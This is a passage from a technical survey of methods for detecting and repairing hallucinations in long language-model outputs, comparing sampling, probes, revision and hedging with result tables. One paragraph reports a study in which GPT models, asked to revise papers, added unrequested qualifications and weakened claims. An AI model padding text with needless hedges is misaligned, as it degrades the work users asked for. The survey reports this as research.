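| 9 and 1 (tower) | 0.095 + 0.230 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3 and 3 (bridge) | 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 | 1.09 |

Ten matching answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. High entropy means low support, so a filter with a cutoff of 0.7 would flag the claim about the bridge and keep the one about the tower.

Grouping by meaning prevents "1889" and "It opened in 1889" from counting as a disagreement. The rule can still separate compatible answers, because "March 1889" entails "1889" but "1889" does not entail "March 1889". Entropy also does not depend on which group the draft belongs to. If the guide had given the year for the tower that appeared in only one of the ten answers, the entropy would still be 0.33, although the other nine would contradict the guide. Comparing the samples with the claim would catch this error.

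Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, which they describe as the subset of hallucinations that are arbitrary as well as incorrect. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than word-level confidence measures, including in long answers. Later tests on long text have been less favourable.

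### Comparing the scorers

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these methods on the same answers. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 500 biographies each and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled every claim and sentence by comparing it with Wikipedia.

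The methods differ in the size of the unit they check (claim or sentence), what they compare it with, and how they measure agreement. The simplest claim-level method uses an entailment model to check each claim against each whole sampled answer, then averages the probabilities of support. Graph methods pool the claims from all the samples, link each claim to the answers that support it, and score it by how central it is in the network. Question methods follow the same steps as semantic entropy but can measure agreement in other ways. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best version of each method for each model.

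| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole samples | 72–79% | 67–72% |
| Graph of claims and samples | 73–80% | 66–72% |
| Questions about each claim | 62–65% | 56–59% |
| Model states its confidence in each claim | 59–69% | 58–65% |
| Best sentence-level method | 65–72% | 57–67% |

Graph methods scored highest in most cases, but always by less than one percentage point, and the simple comparison needs far fewer model calls. Semantic entropy itself scored between 54% and 63% on claims, not far above guessing. The science and geography questions covered only topics with long Wikipedia articles, so those results may not hold for obscure topics, where models are more likely to hallucinate.

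Bouchard and colleagues attribute the poor results of the question methods to the small size of the claims. For example, if the claim is "Katherine Ryan was an actor" and the question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", then "comedian" and "writer" are also correct, so the answers vary even though the claim is true. A question that allows only one answer, such as "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", reveals the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger units containing several facts, so these results don't show that their original version performs this badly.

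The results also suggest that SelfCheckGPT's penalty for details missing from the samples is reasonable. For all five models and both sets of questions, a scorer that required the samples to support a claim did better than one that penalised a claim only when a sample contradicted it. Some true claims lose points because the samples leave them out, but on average a detail that recurs across samples is more likely to be right.

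Even the best scorers are too weak to filter out wrong claims without also losing a lot of correct text. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this would remove about 23 wrong ones and 27 correct ones.

### Reading activations while the model writes

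A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, at every layer of its network. Obeso and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict whether a token belongs to a hallucinated entity. Their linear probe takes the activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the network, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The model already computes these activations to generate text, so the probe can flag an invented name as soon as the model writes it.

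The labels came from the system described earlier, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, and a human checker agreed with 42 of 50 sampled labels. The main probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. A labelled phrase is often longer than the error in it; in "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring every token to scoring the most suspicious token in each phrase. At test time, an entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens.

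A second type, the LoRA probe, adds small trainable adjustments to the model's layers. Obeso and colleagues compared both probes with three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity reflects how improbable the chosen token was, and token entropy reflects how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. For semantic entropy, they cut the answer just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning, which is simpler than Farquhar and colleagues' question method. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on long factual answers (LongFact), medical questions that were not in the training data (HealthBench), and short trivia answers (TriviaQA).

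| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 64% | 81% |
| Token entropy | 71% | 65% | 84% |
| Semantic entropy | 71% | 60% | 81% |
| Linear probe | 87% | 87% | 95% |
| LoRA probe | 90% | 91% | 98% |

On LongFact, the LoRA probe caught 72% of hallucinated entities while wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones, and semantic entropy caught 39% at the same rate of false flags. Part of this difference may come from the labels, since Claude labelled both the training and the test answers, and a probe can learn Claude's labelling patterns, including its mistakes. Asking the model whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination worked fairly well on short answers (81% to 89%) but poorly on long ones (58% to 68%).

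Here too, results on short answers are a poor guide to results on long ones. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 10 points lower than probes trained on long answers. Probes transferred well between models, usually losing only 2 to 4 points on text another model wrote. A filter could therefore check a closed model's text by running that text through an open model.

LoRA probes can change what the model writes. In one configuration for Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 chose the altered model's answers over the original's only 36% of the time. Adding a training penalty for departing from the original model raised this to 53% and left detection almost unchanged.

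Entity probes are also less suited to detecting false connections between real things. In one labelled phrase, for example, the US Senate never ratified something because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. The Senate and Jackson are both real, so an error in the connection between them would not be in either name.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop an answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this cut Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from about 55 per 100 questions to 9, but it also cut correct answers from 21 to 10.

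### When word probabilities are not enough

In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion about probability and entropy. They had Llama 3 8B answer 200 LongFact prompts, split the answers into claims, and checked the claims with Google. This gave 2,394 factual claims and 223 hallucinated ones, and they compared the hallucinated claims with an equal number of factual ones. They averaged probability and entropy over all tokens, over only the least certain tokens, and over only the tokens in names and other entities. None of these averages reliably distinguished hallucinated claims from factual ones better than guessing.

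Their explanation is that a token's probability partly reflects wording. A model can assign a high probability to a fact but split it among several ways of stating that fact, and a long claim has many points where the wording could vary.

This result seems to conflict with SelfCheckGPT, where word probabilities did fairly well, and with the AUROC of about 71% for the same kind of measure in the table above. Differences between the tests could explain this. Many of the GPT-3 passages in SelfCheckGPT were entirely made up, and such passages are easier to detect. Obeso and colleagues scored entities within the full answer, while Qin and colleagues split the answer into claims and scored each claim as a whole. The two groups also used different labels. Word probabilities seem to carry some information about errors, but not enough to filter long text.

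The finding doesn't apply to activations, although Qin and colleagues call probability and entropy "internal states". Their probe did better than sampling. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of factual claims accepted and the share of hallucinated claims flagged, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Model states a probability | 53.4% | 56.3% |
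| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| Model answers "true" or "false" | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Probe on activations | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Model reasons, then answers | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Model fine-tuned to answer | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| RATE-FT | 79.6% | 80.9% |

The proposed remedy, RATE-FT, fine-tunes the model to judge claims, with a short explanation after each verdict in the training data. It also adds an auxiliary task in which a language model turns each claim into a question and the detector learns to answer it correctly. For a false claim about a date, the detector would practise giving the right date as well as answering "false". Enlarging the training set to about the same size with paraphrased claims instead gave only 76.8% on LongFact, so the gain doesn't come simply from more data. Labelling the training data requires web searches, but running the finished detector doesn't.

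The test was balanced, but hallucinations made up only about 8.5% of the claims in the original 200 answers. At that rate, a detector that was right 80% of the time on both kinds of claim would have a precision of only 27%.

### Withholding radiology reports

Sampling also works when the model describes an image. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) applies it to MedVersa and RaDialog, two models that write reports from chest X-rays. RadFlag compares a draft report with ten more reports on the same X-ray, sampled with more randomness. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the draft, and RadFlag flags a sentence if the count is below 6 for MedVersa or below 4 for RaDialog. Zhang and colleagues chose these thresholds on 300 labelled reports so that RadFlag would flag few correct sentences.

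On 208 other reports, 73% of the MedVersa sentences that RadFlag flagged were hallucinations, but it caught only 28% of all the hallucinations. For RaDialog, the figures were 71% and 24%. RadFlag did best on sentences about devices such as tubes and pacemakers, where it flagged 54 hallucinated MedVersa sentences and 9 correct ones. On sentences about the lining of the lungs, it flagged 9 hallucinated ones and 7 correct ones.

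A hospital could also withhold a whole report if it has too many flagged sentences. Zhang and colleagues tried cut-offs of four, three and two, which withheld roughly 5%, 10% and 25% of reports. Before filtering, MedVersa's reports averaged 2.5 hallucinations and RaDialog's 3.1.

| Model | Flagged sentences needed | Reports withheld | Hallucinations per withheld report | Hallucinations per released report |
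|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 4 or more | 11 (5%) | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| MedVersa | 3 or more | 24 (12%) | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| MedVersa | 2 or more | 57 (27%) | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| RaDialog | 4 or more | 13 (6%) | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| RaDialog | 3 or more | 25 (12%) | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| RaDialog | 2 or more | 61 (29%) | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The cut-off clearly identifies bad reports, especially for MedVersa. But even with more than a quarter of MedVersa's reports withheld, the average released one still contains nearly two hallucinations. Counting flagged sentences may also penalise longer reports that mention more findings. At a cut-off of two, the withheld RaDialog reports covered slightly more of the radiologists' findings than the released ones did.

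GPT-4 also decided which sentences were hallucinations, by comparing them with the radiologist's report. It agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences. GPT-4 could make the same mistake in both the flag and the label, which would make RadFlag look more accurate than it is.

### Errors that every sample repeats

All the sampling methods rely on errors varying from sample to sample. The draft clinical note gave the losartan dose as 50 mg when the doctor had said 25 mg. Since 50 mg is the usual starting dose, the model might write it in every sample, and the wrong dose would then get a perfect support score.

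RadFlag's results suggest that repeated errors are common. MedVersa's test reports contained 522 hallucinated sentences, and 375 of them (72%) passed the filter, so at least six of the ten samples supported each one. That figure probably overstates how often the model repeated the same error, because GPT-4 counted a partial match, such as "moderate" for "mild", as support. It also treated a normal finding as supported if a sample didn't mention it, so "no fracture" could pass even if most samples didn't mention bones.

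Sampling more answers doesn't solve this problem, because it only gives a better estimate of what the model tends to write, which may still be false. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, there is a 77% chance that five samples will all contain it. Bouchard and colleagues found that going from one sample to three raised AUROC by 5 to 7 points, but going beyond five usually added less than one point.

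Probes and fine-tuned judges might catch some repeated errors because they learn from labels based on web searches. The trivia test by Obeso and colleagues comes closest to checking this. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five trial runs or wrongly in all five. For the 70B model, the LoRA probe's AUROC was 98%, compared with 81% for semantic entropy. This is encouraging, but the test doesn't isolate repeated errors, because a model can be wrong five times with five different answers.

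### What each method costs

The methods differ widely in how many extra language model calls they need. The table gives the number for a draft with 5 sentences and 25 claims, excluding the call that wrote the draft. The figures for the claim-level sampling methods come from formulas by Bouchard and colleagues, and the others come from the steps of each method.

| Method | Extra language-model calls | How they arise |
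|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | Uses activations from writing the draft |
| Claim against whole samples | 6 | 5 samples, 1 call to split the draft |
| RadFlag | 15 | 10 samples, 1 judgement per sentence |
| Graph of claims and samples | 16 | 5 samples, plus splitting and merging their claims |
| RATE-FT | 26 | 1 call to split the draft, 1 judgement per claim |
| SelfCheckGPT with a judge | 120 | 20 samples, 100 judgements |
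| Questions about each claim | 176 | 1 call to split the draft, then 1 question and 6 answers per claim |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, because sampling a whole answer takes much longer than producing a one-word verdict. The methods that compare claims with samples also need 125 to 375 checks by a small entailment model, which take little compute. Reducing SelfCheckGPT's samples from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation between its scores and human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76, and it would then need 24 calls.

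The probe takes little compute to run, but training it requires labelled answers. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies selling access to closed models generally don't provide. For a closed model, checking claims against about five samples takes the least compute of the better-performing methods.

A detector can also select claims for a web search. Qin and colleagues set two thresholds for RATE-FT, accepted claims that scored above the upper one, flagged those below the lower one, and left the rest for outside checking. This raised balanced accuracy on LongFact from 79.6% to 85.0%, assuming the outside check is always right. The search would not catch errors that the detector confidently accepts.

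## Deleting, replacing, rewriting or regenerating what was flagged

Once a detector flags a claim, the filter must delete, replace, rewrite or regenerate it. These actions need different inputs, and each can add new errors.

| Action | What it takes in | What it returns | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The flagged claim | The text without it | Correct content disappears with the error |
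| Replacement | The claim and a source | Words copied from the source | The copied words may be about something else |
| Rewriting | The claim, usually with evidence | A corrected claim | A new unsupported detail |
| Softening | The claim and a confidence score | A vaguer or more hesitant claim | Doubt about something true |
| Regeneration | The prompt and the text so far | A different sentence | A new hallucination that the detector misses |

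Many systems try one action and fall back on another, usually deletion, when it fails.

### Three repairs of the same claims

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares deletion, replacement and rewriting on the same flagged claims from RAGTruth. One summary in the data reads, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the prison term but not the arrest date.

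| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Replacement | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. |
| Rewriting | She could face 15 years in prison. |

Deletion removes the true prison term along with the false date, while the other two repairs keep the prison term. Deletion loses it partly because the splitter left both facts in one claim. If the splitter had separated them, deletion would have kept the prison term too. Rewriting therefore improves a filter more when each claim combines more facts.

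The full experiment had four stages:

1. A detector trained on RAGTruth flagged 916 of the 2,700 answers in the test set. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 740 of these.
2. A rule-based program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims.
3. A language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, judged whether the source supported each claim. The support score was the probability it gave to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair.
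4. Three strategies repaired these claims, and a fourth copy of each answer stayed as it was for comparison.

The simplest strategy deletes every flagged claim. The replacement strategy swaps the claim for the source fragment that overlaps most with it, or deletes the claim if that fragment fails a check. The rewriting strategy uses a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to rewrite the claim. If the new version fails the check, the strategy tries replacement, then deletion.

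Mulakkayala and colleagues check rewrites with a "do-no-harm gate", which looks for numbers, dates and names that are not in the source and runs the verifier again on the edited text. Of the smaller model's 1,686 proposed rewrites, 913 passed.

| | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Claims replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
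| Claims remaining | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text remaining | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

The rewriting strategy still deleted more than half of the flagged claims, so the comparison is really between deleting all of them and deleting as few as the gate allows.

Three language models then judged whether each of the 916 answers still contained a hallucination. This table gives the share that each model judged faulty.

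| Judge | No repair | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Deletion lowered the share by 39.2 points with Qwen as the judge, 26.1 with Llama and 4.3 with Gemma. Rewriting lowered it by 28.4, 20.9 and 1.5 points, respectively. The strategies ranked in the same order with all three judges, although with Llama the difference between replacement and rewriting was small enough to be due to chance.

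The order is more trustworthy than the percentages. One of the judges, Qwen-2.5-32B, was also the verifier, so it was grading the results of its own deletions. All three judges were also very strict. Before any repair, they found hallucinations in 74% to 98% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean, so even a perfect repair would have left many answers with a bad verdict. Each judge also labelled whole answers, which favours deletion because a shorter answer contains fewer claims to flag. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can get an arbitrarily good score on such a measure by deleting more.

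The benefit also depended on the task. As measured with Qwen, deletion lowered the share of faulty responses by about 48 percentage points for summaries and for answers to questions, but only 34 for business descriptions, which made up 63% of the sample.

The pipeline edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the detector had flagged but the annotators had marked as clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it edited. Across all 176, deletion kept 75% of the text and rewriting kept 90%. Some of these edits may have removed hallucinations that the annotators missed, which RAGTruth is known to contain. But the verifier also flagged claims readily, and most of those claims did not overlap with anything the annotators had marked. The detector at the start of the pipeline limited the damage by passing over another 1,581 clean answers, so the full system edited about 8% of the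 clean answers in the test set. The detector also passed over 203 answers with hallucinations, which later stages could not repair.

The gate can pass a replacement that has little to do with the flagged claim, as it did in one of the restaurant descriptions. The flagged claim was "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." The replacement strategy substituted a sentence from the source, "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." The new sentence passed because the source supports it, and the retention measure counted it as content kept, even though praise for the atmosphere had become a complaint about the menu. The rewriting strategy did better here, with "The ambiance is classy and casual."

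A gate could also check that the new wording answers the same question as the old. This check would have rejected the menu sentence, but it would probably also lead to more deletions. Nobody in this experiment rated whether the repaired answers were complete, useful or pleasant to read, so we can't tell from it which strategy readers would prefer.

### Revising a finished draft

Fact-checking researchers had already built systems that look up evidence for a claim and edit the claim to match. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, adapted this approach to longer text from any language model. Their system used PaLM, a Google language model, in a loop:

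1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the draft that needs checking.
2. The system searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant four-sentence passage.
3. PaLM states what the draft and the passage each imply as the answer, and decides whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM picks out the words to change and edits the draft, altering as little as possible. The system rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the length of the text.
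5. The next question starts from the edited draft.

Gao and colleagues wrote examples to show PaLM the task. In one, a draft says that airflow switches between the nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. An article gives the interval as about two hours, and the edit changes only that figure.

Gao and colleagues measured two things, because an editor could get full marks for support by replacing the draft with any web page. *Attribution* is the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports, according to human raters. *Preservation* is based on how many characters the editor changed:

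preservation = 1 − (character edits / length of the original)

It cannot fall below zero, and it counts as zero if raters think the revision has lost any of the original intent.

On PaLM's answers to factual questions, RARR raised attribution from 35% to 43% and kept the full intent of 90% of the answers. EFEC, an earlier editor given the same evidence, raised attribution to 48% but kept the intent of only 16%, often because it cut a passage down to one sentence. Deletion did best in the RAGTruth experiment for much the same reason, since a short text is easier to support than a long one.

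The trade-off between correcting text and preserving it isn't fixed. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 answers by hand until the evidence supported every sentence, they preserved 88% of the text. So most of the errors needed only small changes, and an automatic editor could keep much of the text it now loses.

RARR edits a claim only when it finds a disagreement with the evidence, so it tends to keep claims for which the search found nothing, including invented ones. It made no edits to 90% of the answers that already had nearly full support. The RAGTruth pipeline is stricter and tries to repair any claim that lacks enough support. This rule makes sense for a clinical note, because the transcript should contain everything in the note, but it would delete many true statements from an answer checked against the web.

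Evidence can also mislead an editor. A draft correctly said that the TV series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed the network to MeTV but kept the dates. Because the page named MeTV, a verifier that compared the edit with the same page might well have approved it.

#### Revision without a source

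Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own draft without looking anything up. The model writes a draft, plans questions about the facts in it, answers them, and uses the answers to write a final version. In the variant that worked best for long text, the model also compares each answer with the draft in a separate step before writing the final version.

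The model answers the questions without seeing the draft, since it would otherwise tend to repeat the draft's errors. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of its names were correct, but it correctly answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names. Open questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" worked better than yes-or-no questions, because the model tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question.

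| Llama 65B writing biographies | FActScore | Facts per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions and answers written together | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Questions answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Separate answers, then explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough count of what revision removed. Unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. In the lists, wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

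Chain-of-Verification's final step rewrites the whole text, so it can change sentences that had no errors, and the method doesn't check the result. The method also can't correct a false claim that the model repeats when asked directly. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, which could search the web, still did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts.

*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses a more general version of this approach. A model plans how to check a text, carries out the plan step by step, and decides whether the text contains a hallucination. If it does, the model uses its own reasoning to revise the text. The same prompts work for several tasks, with one or two sentences changed to describe the task.

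Zhao and Zhang measured separately whether a revision removed the hallucination and whether it was correct. They used GPT-4o-mini to check whether a hallucination remained. A revision counted as correct if an automatic similarity score rated it close enough in meaning to a reference answer. For the maths problems, which had no valid solution, the model had to identify why. These are the results with GPT-3.5-turbo.

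| Task | Hallucinations removed | Successful revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 72.5% | 25.5% |
| Dialogue | 89.0% | 83.0% |
| Summaries | 59.5% | 59.0% |
| Maths problems | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| Self-contradictions | 87.3% | 79.3% |

The gap between removing errors and correcting them is widest in question answering, where a model can often detect a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one. Summaries show almost no gap, probably because the input includes the source document, which contains the right answer. Using DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, raised the rate of successful revisions in question answering to only 37.5%.

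The similarity score is a crude test because it can reject a correct answer in unusual words and accept a wrong answer that differs from the right one by a single digit. The detection step is also weak on questions: with GPT-3.5-turbo, it was right 66.5% of the time on a test set in which half the answers were hallucinated, so it would also send many correct answers to revision.

### Rejecting sentences during writing

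A revision comes after the model has built later sentences on an early mistake. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* presents SHARS, which checks each sentence before the model writes the next one:

1. The model writes a sentence, and the system splits it into facts.
2. For each fact, the model answers several questions several times. The detector, an adapted form of semantic entropy, rejects the fact if the answers vary too much.
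3. If every fact passes, the sentence stays. If none passes, the system discards it. If only some pass, the model writes a new sentence from those facts.
4. The model continues from the text that survived.
5. Writing stops when the model finishes, when it reaches a length limit, or when a set number of sentences in a row have failed completely.

Keeping a discarded sentence in the model's context for the next attempt helps, because the model then moves on to another point instead of restating the same one. The detector's input omits the discarded sentence. When only some of the facts in a sentence pass, giving the model a list of those facts works better than giving it the original sentence with instructions to delete the bad parts, at least for small and medium-sized models.

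Semantic entropy works poorly on questions with several correct answers, as described earlier, so the detector asks the model to give all the valid answers each time. On a set of biographies, this and the other changes raised AUROC from 66% to 73%.

The main test used Qwen3-32B and the biography prompts from FActScore. Self-Endorse, the strongest of the other methods, compares several complete answers with one another.

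| Method | Prompts answered | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, set for more information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, set for precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

Deletion can only shorten a text, but SHARS replaced rejected sentences with new ones and produced more supported facts than ordinary writing. Some of the gain in precision probably comes from refusing prompts about obscure people, about whom ordinary writing contains the most errors. If the averages cover only the prompts that each method answered, the stricter setting gives about 9.1 supported facts per prompt across all prompts, slightly fewer than the 9.7 from ordinary writing.

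In a separate comparison, the system answered 91.8% of prompts when it rewrote mixed sentences. Without this step, it had to discard every sentence that contained an error, and it answered only 54.4%. The share of supported facts was only slightly higher without rewriting, at 73.5% compared with 69.4%.

If no sentence passes at the start, the system declines to answer. If none passes partway through, the answer ends there. This suits an open question, where one true fact is often as good as another, but it would suit a clinical note poorly, because a note has to cover particular things and usually ends with the treatment plan. A note that stopped early could omit the plan and still seem complete.

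*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a gentler rule for summaries of several documents. When a sentence fails its check, the system looks for a better citation if the citation is at fault, and otherwise rewrites the sentence. If the sentence still fails after a set number of attempts, the system drops only that sentence.

Regenerating text also gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. Suppose half of a model's sentences are wrong, and the detector accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Deleting the flagged sentences from a 20-sentence draft leaves 9 correct and 3 wrong. If the system instead keeps generating until it has 20 accepted sentences, about 15 will be correct and 5 wrong. The error rate is 25% either way, but the longer text contains more errors. On an obscure topic where 90% of the sentences are wrong, three-quarters of the accepted ones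 would be wrong. A system that regenerates text therefore needs a rule for when to stop trying.

The calculation leaves out the main benefit, which is that later sentences no longer build on errors. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured this in a related setting, a chain of AI agents that turn figures into a finished report. The share of hallucinations that survived was 42.2 percentage points lower with checks between the stages than with the same checks at the end. The check after the first stage alone caught 75.4% of the hallucinations, while they were still numbers that a program could compare with reference values. Later agents included the rest in conclusions, which are much harder to check.

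Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, found a similar benefit within a single answer. They used probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B to flag doubtful statements, and trained the model to keep, retract or correct each one. Hallucinations fell by 58% when the system chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors to begin with and 13 from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which influenced what it wrote next.

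SHARS needs roughly 10 to 50 times the computation of ordinary generation, because it questions the model repeatedly about every fact. SHARS can use any detector, though, and a probe would need much less computation. A reader also can't watch the answer appear word by word, since the system may still discard the sentence in progress.

### Making a claim less specific

A doubtful claim is often wrong only in its details, so a filter can remove those and keep the rest. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes having the model split its answer into claims and estimate its confidence in each. For any claim below a confidence threshold, the model writes progressively less specific versions, the last of which is empty. The system keeps the most specific version that reaches the threshold.

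In the clinical note, "Lisinopril replaced with losartan 50 mg" had a support score of 0.81, so a threshold of 0.85 would flag it. A less specific version might be "Lisinopril replaced with losartan", and an even less specific one "Blood-pressure drug changed". If the first of these scored 0.95, the filter would keep it, which would remove the wrong dose but preserve the correct drug.

Replacing a specific claim with a vaguer one is safer than a free rewrite because the vaguer claim is true whenever the specific one is. But the vaguer claim may no longer be useful. At the same threshold, "Lungs clear" might become "Lungs examined", which leaves out what the doctor found.

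A filter can also keep the detail and add a hedge such as "possibly". "Possibly losartan 50 mg" still puts the wrong dose in front of the reader, who has to decide what to do about it. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to express uncertainty within long answers, because without such training models tend not to do so or do it inaccurately. The other methods they tested tended to produce vague, general warnings, so a reader couldn't tell which statement to doubt.

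Recent models may weaken claims too much when they revise. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers and asked them to revise each one to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%. When the models were asked only to polish the writing, none of them added unsupported qualifications beyond the level of the originals. Most of those qualifications returned when the request was for scientific accuracy, even with no mention of reviewers.

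Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. Human readers in a small test found the revised text harder to read, while AI reviewers gave it higher scores. A developer who uses a language model to grade repairs could therefore end up with a filter that hedges everything.

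Misplaced hedges do harm as well. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong turns when it didn't hedge, and 34% when hedges appeared on exactly those turns. They accepted correct turns at about the same rate in both cases. When the system placed the hedges itself, 69% of them fell on wrong turns. Acceptance of correct turns that it mistakenly hedged fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of wrong turns that it didn't hedge rose from 56% to 62%. These differences with system-placed hedges were not statistically significant, but they are consistent with readers assuming that statements without hedges have been checked.

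### Putting the text back together

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the ones that remain. The verifier usually checks a version of each claim that makes sense on its own, but the reader sees the original wording, which may depend on the deleted sentence. Suppose a draft note reads: "Her brother has asthma. Her father died of lung cancer. He smoked for forty years." The transcript supports all three sentences, but the filter wrongly flags and deletes the second. "He" now refers to the brother, so a reader would think that he smoked for forty years, although the claim that passed verification was about her father.

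Words such as "this", "therefore" and "the other drug" cause the same problem, and so can a sentence that introduces three reasons when only two remain. The menu sentence in the restaurant description began with "Additionally", which fit its original position in the source.

Correcting a fact can break the reasoning that follows it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a draft says that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four fingers on each hand but left the conclusion unchanged, so a draft that had been wrong but consistent now contradicted itself. On questions that needed this kind of reasoning, the editors that Gao and colleagues tested slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers, by up to 2.6 points, whereas RARR raised accuracy by about 5% on simple factual questions. A filter can avoid some of these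 breaks if it records which claims depend on others and removes them together, as some of the statistical methods do.

Repair can also miss one copy of a repeated error. If a note gives the wrong dose under both "medication" and "plan", and the verifier catches only one, the repaired note contains two different doses. That may be better than repeating the wrong dose, because a reader might notice the conflict.

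One remedy is to write new text from the approved claims, as SHARS does with mixed sentences. This gives smoother prose, but the model may add something while joining the claims. *Attributable by Construction* handles this by having the model cite the claims behind each sentence it writes. It then checks that the cited passages support the sentence as a whole, and splits the sentence to check every fact in it. A filter that only deletes can similarly split the finished text again and rerun the verifier. In the note about the brother, this second pass would extract the claim that he smoked for forty years and find no support for it in the transcript, but it would not detect that the father's cancer was missing.

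## How the threshold trades removed errors for lost content

Raising a filter's threshold catches more errors but also flags more supported claims. How many supported claims it flags depends on how well the verifier distinguishes them from errors and on how common errors are. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with a missing true one.

### One verifier at several thresholds

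Mulakkayala and colleagues tested the verifier from their repair experiment against RAGTruth's human annotations. Of the 6,921 claims they used, 1,206 overlapped a span that the annotators had marked as unsupported. The verifier ranked the claims well, with an AUROC of 88%. The table shows what a filter would remove by deleting every claim that scored below the threshold.

| Threshold | Errors removed | Supported claims removed | Share of supported claims removed | Error rate among remaining claims |
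|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 0% | 17.4% |
| 0.10 | 952 | 1,098 | 19% | 5.2% |
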